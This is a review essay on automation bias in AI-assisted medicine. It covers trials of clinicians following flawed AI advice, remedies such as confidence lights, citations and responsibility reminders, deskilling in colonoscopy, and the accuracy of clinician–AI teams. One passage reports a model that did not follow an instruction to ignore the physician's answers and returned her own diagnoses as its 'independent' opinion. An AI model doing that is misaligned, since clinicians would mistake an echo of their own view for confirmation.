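The experts' estimates improved on average, even though the experts gave up more right answers than they gained. Without time pressure, they were off by 13.6 percentage points unaided and 11.7 with the software. They put a weight of about 0.55 on their own first estimate and 0.44 on the software's, and this kind of averaging can produce both results. Averaging with an adviser who is about as good as oneself is normally sensible, but it will sometimes turn a right answer into a wrong one. For example, if a sample contains 20% tumour cells, the pathologist says 20% and the software says 40%, splitting the difference gives 30%, which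 is on the wrong side of the cutoff.

The experts moved towards the software even when its estimate was worse than their own, although not as far.

For half of the images, a ten-second countdown ran on the screen. The experts gave up a right answer equally often with and without it, 19 times in 280. But their wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. They also relied more on the software when hurried. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely), their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Lyell and colleagues had found no effect of interruptions on medical students, so the research on busy clinicians remains mixed. A countdown is also a poor imitation of a long list of cases at the end of a shift.

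### Experience and missed findings

Experience gave some protection against wrong advice in nearly all of these studies. More experienced pathologists relied less on the software, and in Dratsch's study, very experienced radiologists did better than less experienced ones when the suggestions were wrong.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a sharper contrast. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak, bulging spots in an artery) on brain scans with and without AI, and on some scans the AI marked something harmless. The inexperienced readers judged these scans normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the false marks. The very experienced readers judged them normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. However, each experience group had only three readers, so one unusually stubborn or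 suggestible person could have changed the results.

Small numbers are a worse problem in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which gave clinicians real children's records and software that suggested whether the child had autism. When the software was wrong, trainees were right in none of four decisions (0%) and fully trained clinicians were right in four of six (67%).

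Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a much larger study, found a similar pattern. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, used an AI dermatology tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Those with more clinical training were much less swayed by fluent but wrong explanations, though the effect did not disappear completely.

Expertise may help less when the software misses something and so gives no advice. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten professional breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, who each examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many of the AI's errors, but when the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cancers unaided.

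### Would wrong advice from a colleague do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, object to the way Qazi and colleagues interpret their trial. They argue that the trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source. A doctor may well also follow a senior colleague who suggests the wrong disease. Everyone in the trial knew that the advice came from ChatGPT, and the two groups differed only in whether it contained errors, so the trial cannot show that the physicians would have resisted the same errors from a person.

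A different control group would help separate the effect of the errors from the effect of automation. Some physicians would read the flawed advice under ChatGPT's name, and others would read the same text under a human specialist's name. If both groups did equally badly, the errors alone would explain the harm. Any extra harm in the ChatGPT group would be specific to automation. A third group with no advice would show whether physicians did worse with the advice, under either name, than on their own.

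Several years before Qazi's trial, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) compared physicians' responses to AI and human advice in *Do as AI say*. They gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Inaccurate advice made the physicians' diagnoses significantly worse under either label. Doctors from internal and emergency medicine, who have less expertise in reading X-rays than radiologists do, were more susceptible.

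The radiologists in the study rated advice lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI. A low opinion of the source evidently isn't enough to prevent harm from bad advice, which fits what Vinas and colleagues found about attitudes to AI.

An earlier experiment by Vinas and colleagues is further evidence for the objection, though they don't present it that way. They gave members of the public almost the same task, without explicitly saying that an AI had classified the patients. Those participants also treated the "high-sensitivity" patients more often and judged the drug more effective for them.

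So the available evidence favours Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but it doesn't fully answer the question about LLMs. Gaube and colleagues tested the effect of a label on advice that people had written. Unlike a colleague, an LLM can produce a confident, well-organised argument for any diagnosis in seconds. Someone would have to repeat the comparison with text from an LLM to find out whether this matters.

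Part of the disagreement is also about what "automation bias" means, because a doctor can show it even if she accepts wrong advice from people just as readily. Hospitals still have a practical reason to worry about software in particular, because it can give advice on every patient, often before the doctor has formed her own opinion. When she asks a colleague about a difficult case, she has usually looked at it herself first, and they talk it over.

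### From the experiment to the hospital

None of these rates can be applied directly to clinical practice, most obviously because the software in the experiments was wrong far more often than products in clinical use generally are. It gave wrong suggestions for 30% of the last 40 mammograms in Dratsch's study, half of the AI predictions in Jabbour's study came from the biased model, and half of the recommendations in Qazi's flawed-advice group contained errors.

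The number of patients affected depends on how often the software is wrong and how often clinicians follow its wrong advice. If clinicians follow 60% of wrong advice, they will make 18 mistakes in every 100 cases when the software is wrong in 30 of them, but only about one when it is wrong in 2. The total number of errors in an experiment would therefore greatly overstate the danger in a hospital where the software is wrong much less often.

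However, the 60% probably wouldn't stay the same, because frequent mistakes make people wary. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed radiographers and students X-rays with the output of a model that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. Each participant saw three examinations in about 15 minutes, and their trust in the AI had fallen by the end. Dratsch's ten correct suggestions at the start would build far less trust than a year of good performance. In this respect, the experiments may well understate how likely a clinician is to follow a given piece of wrong advice.

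The mix of cases is artificial as well. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half of the mammograms came from women with cancer. Radiologists using standard reading in the Swedish screening trial found 5 cancers in every 1,000 women. Someone who expects cancer in half the images is likely to search harder than someone who has seen two hundred healthy women since the last case, so a reader study might underestimate how many cancers radiologists miss when the software misses them too.

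Simulated cases also remove many of the ways a clinician could discover a mistake. Rosbach's pathologists had no clinical history and no other slides from the same patient, and Vinas's doctors had only a label. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient again, order another test, ask a colleague or wait a few hours. The experiments therefore probably overstate how often clinicians follow wrong advice in practice.

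A written vignette makes one part of the job easier, though, because somebody has already collected the relevant facts. In a real consultation, the doctor has to decide what to ask. If the software suggests a diagnosis early, she may never ask the question that would have ruled it out. A vignette study cannot detect that kind of error, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on LLMs comes from text vignettes or similarly structured tasks.

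Nobody is harmed when a participant gets a vignette wrong, and this could distort the results in either direction. Some may accept the software's answer to finish sooner, when they would have checked it for a real patient. Others may be unusually careful because they know researchers will mark their answers and they have no ringing phone or full waiting room to distract them. In an editorial about Jabbour's trial, quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Rohan Khera of Yale University and his co-authors argued that the usual time pressures would probably compound errors from automation bias. Rosbach's results with the countdown lend this some support.

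Finally, the models are old. GPT-4o is well behind the LLMs that doctors can use now. Newer models should give wrong advice less often, but their remaining errors are likely to be concentrated in hard cases, where a doctor would struggle to recognise them. We can't tell from the trial whether the errors that Qazi's team inserted by hand were easier or harder to spot than those.

Trials with real patients avoid most of these problems, but they generally measure whether clinicians find more disease with AI, not how often they follow a wrong suggestion. To count that, researchers need the clinician's answer from before the AI made its suggestion, but real systems most commonly give their recommendation before the clinician decides, according to Vinas and colleagues.

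## What helps clinicians catch errors, and what weakens that ability?

Hospitals need remedies that improve appropriate reliance, meaning that clinicians follow the software's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Remedies that simply make clinicians more suspicious could lead them to reject correct advice too, and switching the software off would remove that advice entirely. Most proposed remedies change what clinicians see or do when making a decision. They also depend on clinicians being able to recognise an error, and regular use of the software may weaken that skill.

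### Displays of uncertainty

Displaying uncertainty shows clinicians which recommendations most need checking. Suppose software gives wrong advice for 10 of 100 patients and marks 20 of its recommendations as doubtful, including 8 of the wrong ones. A doctor who checks only those 20 makes 2.5 checks for every error she could find, compared with 10 if she checked all 100. But the two unmarked errors now look like confident advice, so she is probably less likely to notice them.

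Ihsan Qazi's group in Lahore tested such a display after their earlier trial found that flawed LLM advice misled even trained physicians. In the new trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (posted in June 2026), 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six written cases. They could open a panel with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw a *nudge*, a change in presentation that steers people towards a better decision without limiting their choices.

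At the top of the panel, the nudge showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, to set realistic expectations. Below that were an accuracy rating for the recommendation itself and a coloured light, both based on the average judgment of three LLMs from different families. According to the trial's registry record, reproduced in Syfrah (2026), red meant that the three models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and orange meant that it was at or above that level but below 100%. Green meant 100% confidence, though the standard warnings still applied.

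The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in, and the leading diagnosis carried the most weight.

It is not clear whether the nudge also made physicians reject more of the correct advice, as a red or orange light on a good recommendation easily could. The registered outcomes were the overall score and the accuracy of the leading diagnosis, and neither separates the cases with correct advice from the cases with errors. The average does put some limit on how much harm the nudge could have done. It must have raised scores by about 15 points in the three cases with wrong advice if it made no difference in the three with correct advice, and by about 20 points if it lowered scores by 5 in those three.

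The physicians did better overall either way, but only because half of the recommendations were wrong. If software is wrong in one case in 20, a loss of 5 points on good advice would outweigh a gain of 20 points on bad advice. Hospitals would therefore need to know how the nudge affects physicians' responses to correct advice before adopting it.

The errors in the trial were also unusually easy for the coloured light to catch, because the researchers had added them themselves and there was no particular reason for the other three models to make the same ones. When an LLM makes a mistake of its own, models trained on much the same text are probably more likely to make it too, and the wrong answer could then get a green light. Because the trial tested the accuracy reminder and the light together, it can't show whether the reminder alone, which is much cheaper, would have worked as well.

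### Citations

Clinicians might also catch more errors if they could see the evidence behind the advice. Explanations of a model's predictions did little to protect the clinicians in Jabbour's trial, but citations seem more promising because a clinician can read the source and judge it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* with an assistant called CORA. It searches clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook, uses an LLM to answer from the passages it finds, and lists those passages.

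Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first chose an answer unaided, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, with the relevant sentences highlighted. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

Over the 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 mistakes and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. When they disagreed with CORA, their response depended heavily on whether they thought at least one citation supported its answer.

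| Situation | Physician saw support | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who saw support gave up their own answer 77% of the time when CORA was right and 65% of the time when it was wrong, so they hardly distinguished between the two. Physicians who saw no support resisted nearly all of CORA's errors but also missed 33 chances to correct their own.

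Apparent support from a citation both helps and misleads physicians, because answers that seem supported are usually right. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians who rated them saw support, and on 66% of the others. Physicians who see support therefore have good reason to move towards CORA's answer, and doing so corrected 93 mistakes but turned 15 right answers into wrong ones. But a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. In an invented example, CORA is asked how to treat acne in a pregnant woman. It answers "doxycycline" and cites a genuine guideline passage that recommends the drug for acne. A hurried reader might count that as support, although the passage doesn't mention pregnancy, when doctors normally avoid doxycycline. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes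 the answer look verifiable.

The table doesn't prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds, because Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found the answer convincing for other reasons and then judged its sources generously. The physicians may also have felt least sure of themselves on the questions where CORA was persuasively wrong. The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions, and the confidence interval for the 8 of 23 runs from 17% to 53%.

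A causal effect is still plausible. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which citations raised people's trust in LLM answers even when the citations were random, though the participants weren't experts and the research measured only self-reported trust. To test for a causal effect, the team proposes an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with supporting passages, contradicting passages, passages that are only on the same subject, or no passages. The experiment would also help explain the overall gain in accuracy, some of which may have come from giving the physicians a second look at each question.

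### A reminder of who is responsible

If clinicians check less because they feel the software shares their responsibility, a clear statement of who is responsible might make them check more. Liu and Wu compared several such statements in a trial published in July 2026, *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They recruited licensed physicians through a Chinese online platform and analysed results for 96 of them, 24 in each of four groups.

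One group read that physicians bore full responsibility for the diagnosis. Another read that physicians and the AI's developers shared it equally. A third group had a "dynamic" rule, which reminded physicians of their accountability when they disagreed with the AI. The control group received no rule. Each physician diagnosed ten cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons, and could revise their answer if the two diagnoses differed.

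The four groups did about equally well before they saw the advice. Afterwards, physicians under the dynamic rule were right in 71.7% of cases, compared with 59.2% in the control group, a difference of 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 21). Physicians under the full responsibility rule did about as well as the control group, at 59.6%. Those under the equal responsibility rule were right least often, at 49.6%, although the difference from the control group could be due to chance. Their confidence also matched their accuracy much less closely than the control group's did.

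Telling physicians that they alone were responsible therefore had no effect, much as making pilots accountable had no significant effect in Mosier's research. The timing of the reminder may matter more. A physician who reads a statement before the first case may have stopped thinking about it by the seventh, whereas the dynamic rule reminded her of her responsibility just when she had a disagreement to resolve.

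The trial doesn't establish that the dynamic rule helped physicians catch the AI's mistakes. Liu and Wu don't mention any deliberate errors in the advice or report how often GPT-5.2 was right. Physicians under the dynamic rule agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than the control group, so they may have gained mainly by accepting good advice. But physicians under the equal rule also agreed and revised more often, and they were 22 points less accurate. If the two groups received similar advice, the physicians under the dynamic rule must have been much better at choosing when to take it. That would be an improvement in appropriate reliance, but confirming it would require separate results for right and wrong advice.

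This trial also assigned responsibility only through an on-screen statement. The patients were imaginary, so participants could not be sued for mistakes. Liu and Wu warn that alert fatigue could make the reminders less effective over time.

### Training in AI's weaknesses

Training is supposed to work by teaching clinicians what kinds of mistakes to expect. Qazi's earlier trial had no untrained group, so it couldn't measure this effect. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) studied 185 second-year medical students who heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations and then worked on a case with a chatbot. The students ranked the possible diagnoses before and after using it.

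Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26, and the students whose initial rankings were weakest gained most. Students whose accuracy changed in either direction rated the AI as more influential than those whose accuracy stayed the same. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. Because every student heard the lecture, Hayden and colleagues couldn't measure its effect.

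The nudge trial gives some indirect evidence about the limits of training. All participants had completed at least ten hours of instruction on LLMs, including practice in evaluating their output, and the nudge still raised scores. A doctor who knows that LLMs make mistakes still needs medical knowledge to judge whether a particular recommendation is wrong. Sánchez reports that knowledge gaps contribute to diagnostic failures about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at the biases has had inconsistent results.

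### Recording one's own judgment first

Clinicians should be less prone to anchoring if they commit to an answer before they see the AI's. A doctor who has already written "blood clot in the lung" will notice that the software's diagnosis, "pneumonia", differs from hers, and will have to decide how to resolve the disagreement.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer doesn't eliminate deference. Chanda's physicians all answered first, and they still gave up 17 of 48 right answers when CORA was wrong. Hayden's students ranked their diagnoses first, and 26 of them did worse after using the chatbot. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer at the start, so the losses might have been greater if participants hadn't answered first. Everett and colleagues compared answering before and after seeing the AI's answer in a randomised trial, and found similar accuracy.

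Committing to an answer first may also make clinicians cling to their own mistakes. In 61 of the 171 cases in which a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician did not adopt CORA's answer, perhaps partly because they had just recorded a different one.

Forming a judgment before seeing the software's output suits some tasks better than others. A radiologist can read a scan before switching on the software's marks. A doctor performing a colonoscopy cannot easily do the same with software that marks growths on live video, because the camera may have moved on by the time she has formed her own view. If the software summarises a patient's record, a doctor would have to read the whole record first, and would then have little use for the summary.

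### Deskilling in colonoscopy

A coloured light or a reminder can prompt a clinician to look again, but she still has to recognise the error. *Deskilling*, in which people lose a skill because they leave the task to a machine, could take that ability away. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

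Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021. The software then switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

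The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. The rate fell at all four centres, and the association with AI remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. However, the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

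Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they used AI to help find growths.

The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could account for the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. Budzyń and colleagues couldn't check whether doctors were rushing because they had no data on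 withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) considers differences between the earlier and later patients a major concern and thinks the statistical adjustment probably did not remove them all. Zhou adds that the result may not apply in the US because the doctors' overall unaided rate of 25.7% is well below the US target of 35%. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also cautioned against blaming AI alone.

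The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. In the three months after the software was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations, no better than the 28.4% they had achieved without it a few months earlier. In randomised trials, such software raises the rate by about 8 percentage points on average. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the software could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, which seems at least as likely. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that loss of skill also affected earlier trials, in which doctors accustomed to AI may have performed unusually badly without it and so made the software look better than it was.

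Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. If AI did cause the fall, the doctors' habits may have changed rather than their skill. For example, they may have waited for the software's marks even on days when it was off. That would be closer to automation complacency than deskilling, and they might recover quickly once they noticed it.

A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline. Taishi Okumura and colleagues studied 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies at a single centre in Japan from 2021 to 2023, matching patients examined with the software to similar patients examined without it. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who already had high detection rates continued to improve in their unaided examinations, and those with low rates stayed about the same. Another commentary, *Long-term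 learning and not deskilling*, calls the result a "reassuring signal".

It is reassuring, especially because the study lasted twelve times as long as the Polish follow-up. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a modest loss of skill from relying on AI. Only a comparison with similar doctors who never used the software could rule this out. So the two studies together leave deskilling among experienced doctors possible but unproven. Budzyń and two co-authors acknowledge this in a published reply to their critics, calling their study "hypothesis-generating" and asking for research into whether the effect is genuine.

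In a letter responding to the study and sharing its title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) question whether a loss of unaided skill would always matter. They prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who can trust the software to spot growths may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is unavailable or misleading.

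Doctors may need those skills even when the software is working. The detection rate in Budzyń's study left out sessile serrated lesions, another type of growth that can lead to cancer. In their reply, he and his co-authors agree that deskilling could affect detection of these lesions more, because finding them takes more mental effort.

### Trainees who never learn the skill

An experienced doctor who loses a skill may be able to recover it, but a trainee who has used AI from her first week might never acquire it. In a letter printed next to that of van de Sande and colleagues, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that doctors using polyp-detection software end up "looking for AI markings and not for polyps". Trainees could then fail to learn the systematic search that the best doctors use. Current software wouldn't correct them, because it doesn't warn doctors who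 withdraw the camera too quickly or leave part of the bowel wall out of view.

Studies like Budzyń's can't detect this problem because they compare doctors' unaided performance before and after AI was introduced, and trainees who have always had AI have no earlier performance to compare. Researchers would have to train one group with the software and another without it, then test both unaided. Budzyń and his co-authors acknowledge that the evidence on trainees is scarce, and everyone in their study had finished training.

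The worry is serious because experience is one of the better protections against wrong advice, as in Dratsch's mammography experiment. The very experienced radiologists in that study probably learned to read mammograms mostly without AI. If the next generation learns with AI from the start, twenty years of practice may not protect them as well.

Medicine has little reason to preserve every skill, though. Few people mind that doctors use calculators for arithmetic, because calculators are almost never wrong. Detection software does make mistakes that clinicians need to catch, so teaching the unaided skill remains worthwhile as long as a human check adds something. The trainees who most need that skill may also be the most tempted to rely on the software, because weaker performers gain most from it, as Hayden's students did.

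Levartovsky and Kopylov propose that trainees have regular sessions with the AI off and take formal competence tests. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend similar "AI-off practice" for qualified staff, in routine work or in simulation. They also recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately.

### Remedies in routine care

The trials of the nudge, the citations and the responsibility rule, and the exercise after Hayden's lecture, all used written cases, so they can't show whether doctors still notice a coloured light after six months or read the cited passages when the waiting room is full. Sánchez suggests that hospitals track how often clinicians disagree with software and audit how well they perform without it, but says this proposal still needs testing.

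The Polish centres came closest to testing AI-off practice with real patients, though they didn't set out to. After the centres introduced the software, their doctors did 47% of their examinations in the study without it. If AI caused the fall in detection, working unaided nearly half the time was not enough to prevent it, and hospitals would need something more structured than switching the software off on certain days. If the change in patients caused it, the study gives no reason to require AI-off practice for experienced doctors.

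Testing a remedy in routine care is feasible, because health systems have already tested the software that way. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration. The study compared 42 randomly selected facilities that had received detection software with 97 that had not, and found that the software raised detection whatever the doctor's skill. A health system could likewise introduce a confidence light or scheduled AI-off sessions at some hospitals first. To learn whether clinicians were rejecting more bad advice or just more advice overall, it would need to record their own answers before they saw the software's, at least for a sample of patients.

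## Do clinicians and AI together do better than either alone?

Training, reminders and AI-off practice are worth the trouble only if a clinician's check improves the final decisions. Whether it makes them more accurate depends on three probabilities. Let *a* be the chance that the AI is right, *c* the chance that the clinician keeps its advice when it is right, and *d* the chance that she replaces its advice with the right answer when it is wrong. The two together are right with probability

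*ac* + (1 − *a*)*d*

Here *ac* is the share of patients for whom the AI was right and the clinician kept its advice, and (1 − *a*)*d* is the share for whom the AI was wrong and the clinician corrected it.

Suppose the AI is right for 950 of 1,000 patients and the clinician accepts 98% of its correct advice. She wrongly overrules it for 19 patients, so together they do better than the AI alone only if she corrects more than 19 (38%) of its 50 mistakes. If the AI is right for only 800 patients, she wrongly overrules it for 16 and needs to correct more than 16 (8%) of its 200 mistakes.

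| AI's accuracy | Right answers she spoils, per 1,000 patients | AI mistakes, per 1,000 patients | Share of mistakes she must correct to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 200 | 8% |
| 90% | 18 | 100 | 18% |
| 95% | 19 | 50 | 38% |
| 98% | 19.6 | 20 | 98% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 10 | Impossible |

When the AI is right 99% of the time, this clinician makes the results worse even if she catches all 10 of its mistakes in 1,000 cases, because she adds nearly 20 of her own. If she caught only half of the AI's mistakes, she would have to overrule fewer than about 1 in 200 of its correct recommendations to improve the results.

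As AI improves, clinician review becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone. The clinician probably also becomes less likely to correct any given mistake, since the remaining mistakes are harder to spot. But she may learn to overrule good advice less often.

The formula fits the results for CORA, the dermatology assistant that Chanda and colleagues tested. Their counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians' final answer was wrong in 67 of those 644 decisions and right in 31 of the other 92. Their final accuracy was 82.6%, which was better than their unaided accuracy but below CORA's own. To match CORA, they would have had to correct 67 of its 92 mistakes.

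Accuracy doesn't measure how serious errors are. A clinician who wrongly overrules the AI for 19 patients with mild rashes, but stops 10 others from getting a fatal dose, does a great deal of good even though she lowers the accuracy score. She may also have information about the patient that the AI lacks, but studies that give both the same written case remove this advantage.

The right decision sometimes depends on what the patient wants. An 85-year-old might refuse an operation even if it offers her the best chance of survival. Someone has to explain the options and get her consent, and someone has to answer for the decision if it goes wrong. These are good reasons to keep a clinician involved, but not all of them require rechecking the AI's diagnosis, since a clinician could discuss an operation with a patient without rereading the scan.

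### Experiments with written cases

In 2024, Ethan Goh, Robert Gallo and colleagues published *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, in which physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their scores. Physicians with only conventional resources had a median score of 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. One proposed explanation was that the physicians didn't know how to prompt an LLM, and about a third had never used generative AI.

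Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tried to close that gap by changing how physicians and the model worked together. They gave GPT-4 long instructions that made it analyse each case itself, compare its analysis with the physician's, and comment on where they disagreed. Seventy US physicians each had an hour to work through up to six of the cases Goh's team had used. Some saw the AI's analysis before they answered. The others answered first, using conventional resources, and revised their answers after seeing the analysis.

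Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who used it as a second opinion scored 75% before seeing it and 82% after. The AI alone averaged 87%. The difference between the AI and the assisted physicians could be due to chance, but the researchers scored only 30 of the AI's responses, too few to detect a small advantage for either.

Everett and colleagues credit the new workflow for the improvement over Goh's results, since physicians and AI each had similar baseline scores in the two studies. But the two groups of physicians also differed. Only 8% of Everett's were new to generative AI, so some of the improvement may have come from experience.

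The second-opinion group recorded answers before and after seeing the AI's advice, so the trial shows how often the advice helped. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. However, these figures combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they can't be used to estimate *d*, the rate at which physicians correct the AI's mistakes.

The trial also found that an AI's second opinion may not be independent. Everett and colleagues told the model to ignore the physician's answers when forming its own, but it apparently didn't always do so. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it answered first. A physician who asks an AI to check her diagnosis may therefore get her own opinion back and mistake it for confirmation.

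*First, do NOHARM*, a study of treatment plans by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, found a larger gap between assisted physicians and AI than the one seen in diagnosis. It used 100 cases adapted from messages in which generalist doctors asked specialists for advice. Panels of physicians, mostly specialists, rated more than 4,000 possible actions by how much each would help or harm the patient. A plan scored well if it included the appropriate actions and left out the harmful ones, and a severe error counted 24 times as much as a mild one.

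In a randomised trial in April 2026, 101 US generalist physicians each wrote plans for six of these cases. They did two with conventional resources, two with a chatbot running GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked, including AI. Their plans were better when they had access to AI, but still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. The physicians often left out good recommendations that the chatbot had given them, and on average they exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it per case.

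Wu and colleagues also calculated what the physicians would have scored if they had added all the chatbot's recommendations to their own plans. The combined plans beat both the physicians' plans and the chatbot's advice, so the physicians must have thought of useful things that the chatbot had not mentioned. This is the best evidence in the study that a team could beat either member alone. But the chatbot gave its advice in short conversations, and the same model might have scored higher with a carefully written prompt. The calculation also assumes that physicians accept every recommendation without checking it.

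The scoring may exaggerate the AI's lead over physicians. The program that graded the plans often marked an action as missing when the plan implied it but didn't state it, and many of the items marked as missing concerned counselling and follow-up. An experienced doctor may not bother to write that the patient should come back if she gets worse, whereas an LLM usually will.

Wu and colleagues' separate tests of AI systems are less reassuring about unsupervised use. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Omissions are especially hard for human reviewers to catch, because a plan that leaves out an essential blood test can look complete. The clinician would have to think of the test herself, and if she could do that reliably, she would have less need for the AI.

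The strongest evidence so far that AI can outperform doctors on difficult diagnoses comes from Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. It directs a simulated panel of experts who decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. The study, published in *Science* in October 2026, tested it on a benchmark that Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe in *SDBench*. The AI or physician starts with a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. A program called the gatekeeper answers questions and supplies test results from the full case, and makes up realistic results for tests the case doesn't include. A separate program then judges the diagnosis.

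On 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The system's lead over physicians depends a good deal on what the physicians were allowed to use. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 preprint of the study, reported that the system was four times as accurate as experienced physicians. In the 2026 results, it was about four times as accurate as physicians without references, but only about 2.3 times as accurate as those with them. The physicians were also generalists working alone on cases that often call for specialists, and a hospital would normally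 let them ask a colleague.

The study had no group of physicians working with MAI-DxO, so it can't show whether they would improve or worsen its results. The formula gives a rough idea of how hard it might be to improve them. Suppose a physician could correct 36% of the system's mistakes on the complex cases, which is the same as her accuracy across all the complex cases. That is probably generous, since the cases the system gets wrong are likely to be hard for her too. She would still have to keep at least 93% of its correct diagnoses to avoid lowering its accuracy, even though she would have got most of those cases wrong on her own.

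Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will evaluate the same patients independently. The study could show whether the system and the physicians make mistakes on different patients, and so how much a team could gain if it always chose the right diagnosis when either had it. The researchers would also have to let some of the physicians see the system's advice to find out how much a real team gains.

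### A trial in Kenyan clinics

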